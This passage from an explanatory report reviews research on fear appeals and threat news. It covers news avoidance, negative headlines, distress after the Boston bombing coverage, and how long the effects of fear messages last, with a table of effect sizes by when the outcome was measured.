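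These results are compatible with the chain experiments. People in the chains had to say something about a subject with good and bad sides, and the bad side was apparently more memorable. People in the networks were deciding whether to raise an alarm at all. A real warning may spread slowly at first because people are reluctant to raise it, then become more one-sided once it is widely discussed.

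### Avoiding the news and seeking more of it

Witte's theory predicts that frightened people who feel helpless will look away, and many people do avoid the news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of almost 50 countries, 40% said they sometimes or often avoided it, up from 29% in 2017, when the survey covered fewer countries. The most common reason was that news put them in a bad mood. Some said there was nothing they could do with the information, which is close to what Witte described. But the survey doesn't show that stories about existential threats make people avoid the news, because it asked about news in general, and much of what people avoid is politics and war.

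In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed thousands of headline tests run by the website Upworthy and found that negative words increased clicks. Words associated with sadness also increased clicks, while words associated with fear slightly reduced them. Editors who want more readers therefore have a reason to write negative headlines, but not necessarily frightening ones.

Worry leads some people to follow more news. Rebecca Thompson and colleagues followed more than 4,000 Americans for three years after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Those who had seen more coverage of the attack tended to be more distressed six months later and, after that, more worried about future violence. They then followed more coverage of the 2016 shooting at an Orlando nightclub and were more distressed by it. The study was not an experiment, and anxious people may have watched more from the start. Still,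 it suggests that while some people turn off frightening news, others may be unable to stop following it.

### How long the effects last

Most experiments end too soon to show whether the effects last. Everyone in the 63-country test answered in one sitting, and the chain experiments measured people's views right after they passed the message on. In about four in five of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could sort by timing, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message.

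| When researchers measured the outcome | Effect if the message mentioned death | Effect if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

The effects appear to last more than two weeks and may even grow, but the rows describe different studies rather than the same people over time. In the middle row, one effect is large and the other almost zero, which shows how unreliable such small groups of studies can be. Researchers may also be more likely to follow people for weeks when testing an intensive campaign.

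A short-lived fear can be enough if the action is quick. Someone frightened into getting a vaccine on Monday is still protected on Friday, when the fear has gone. Reducing the risk of nuclear war or climate change usually takes years of voting, campaigning and spending, and fear appeals had only about half as much effect on repeated actions as on one-time actions.

*The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow* also held people's attention for only a few weeks. Researchers studied each film's effects separately, while people who follow the news may see a new catastrophe every week. Thompson's three-year study comes closest to measuring such repeated exposure, but it concerned bombings and shootings. No comparable study has followed people through years of coverage of existential threats.
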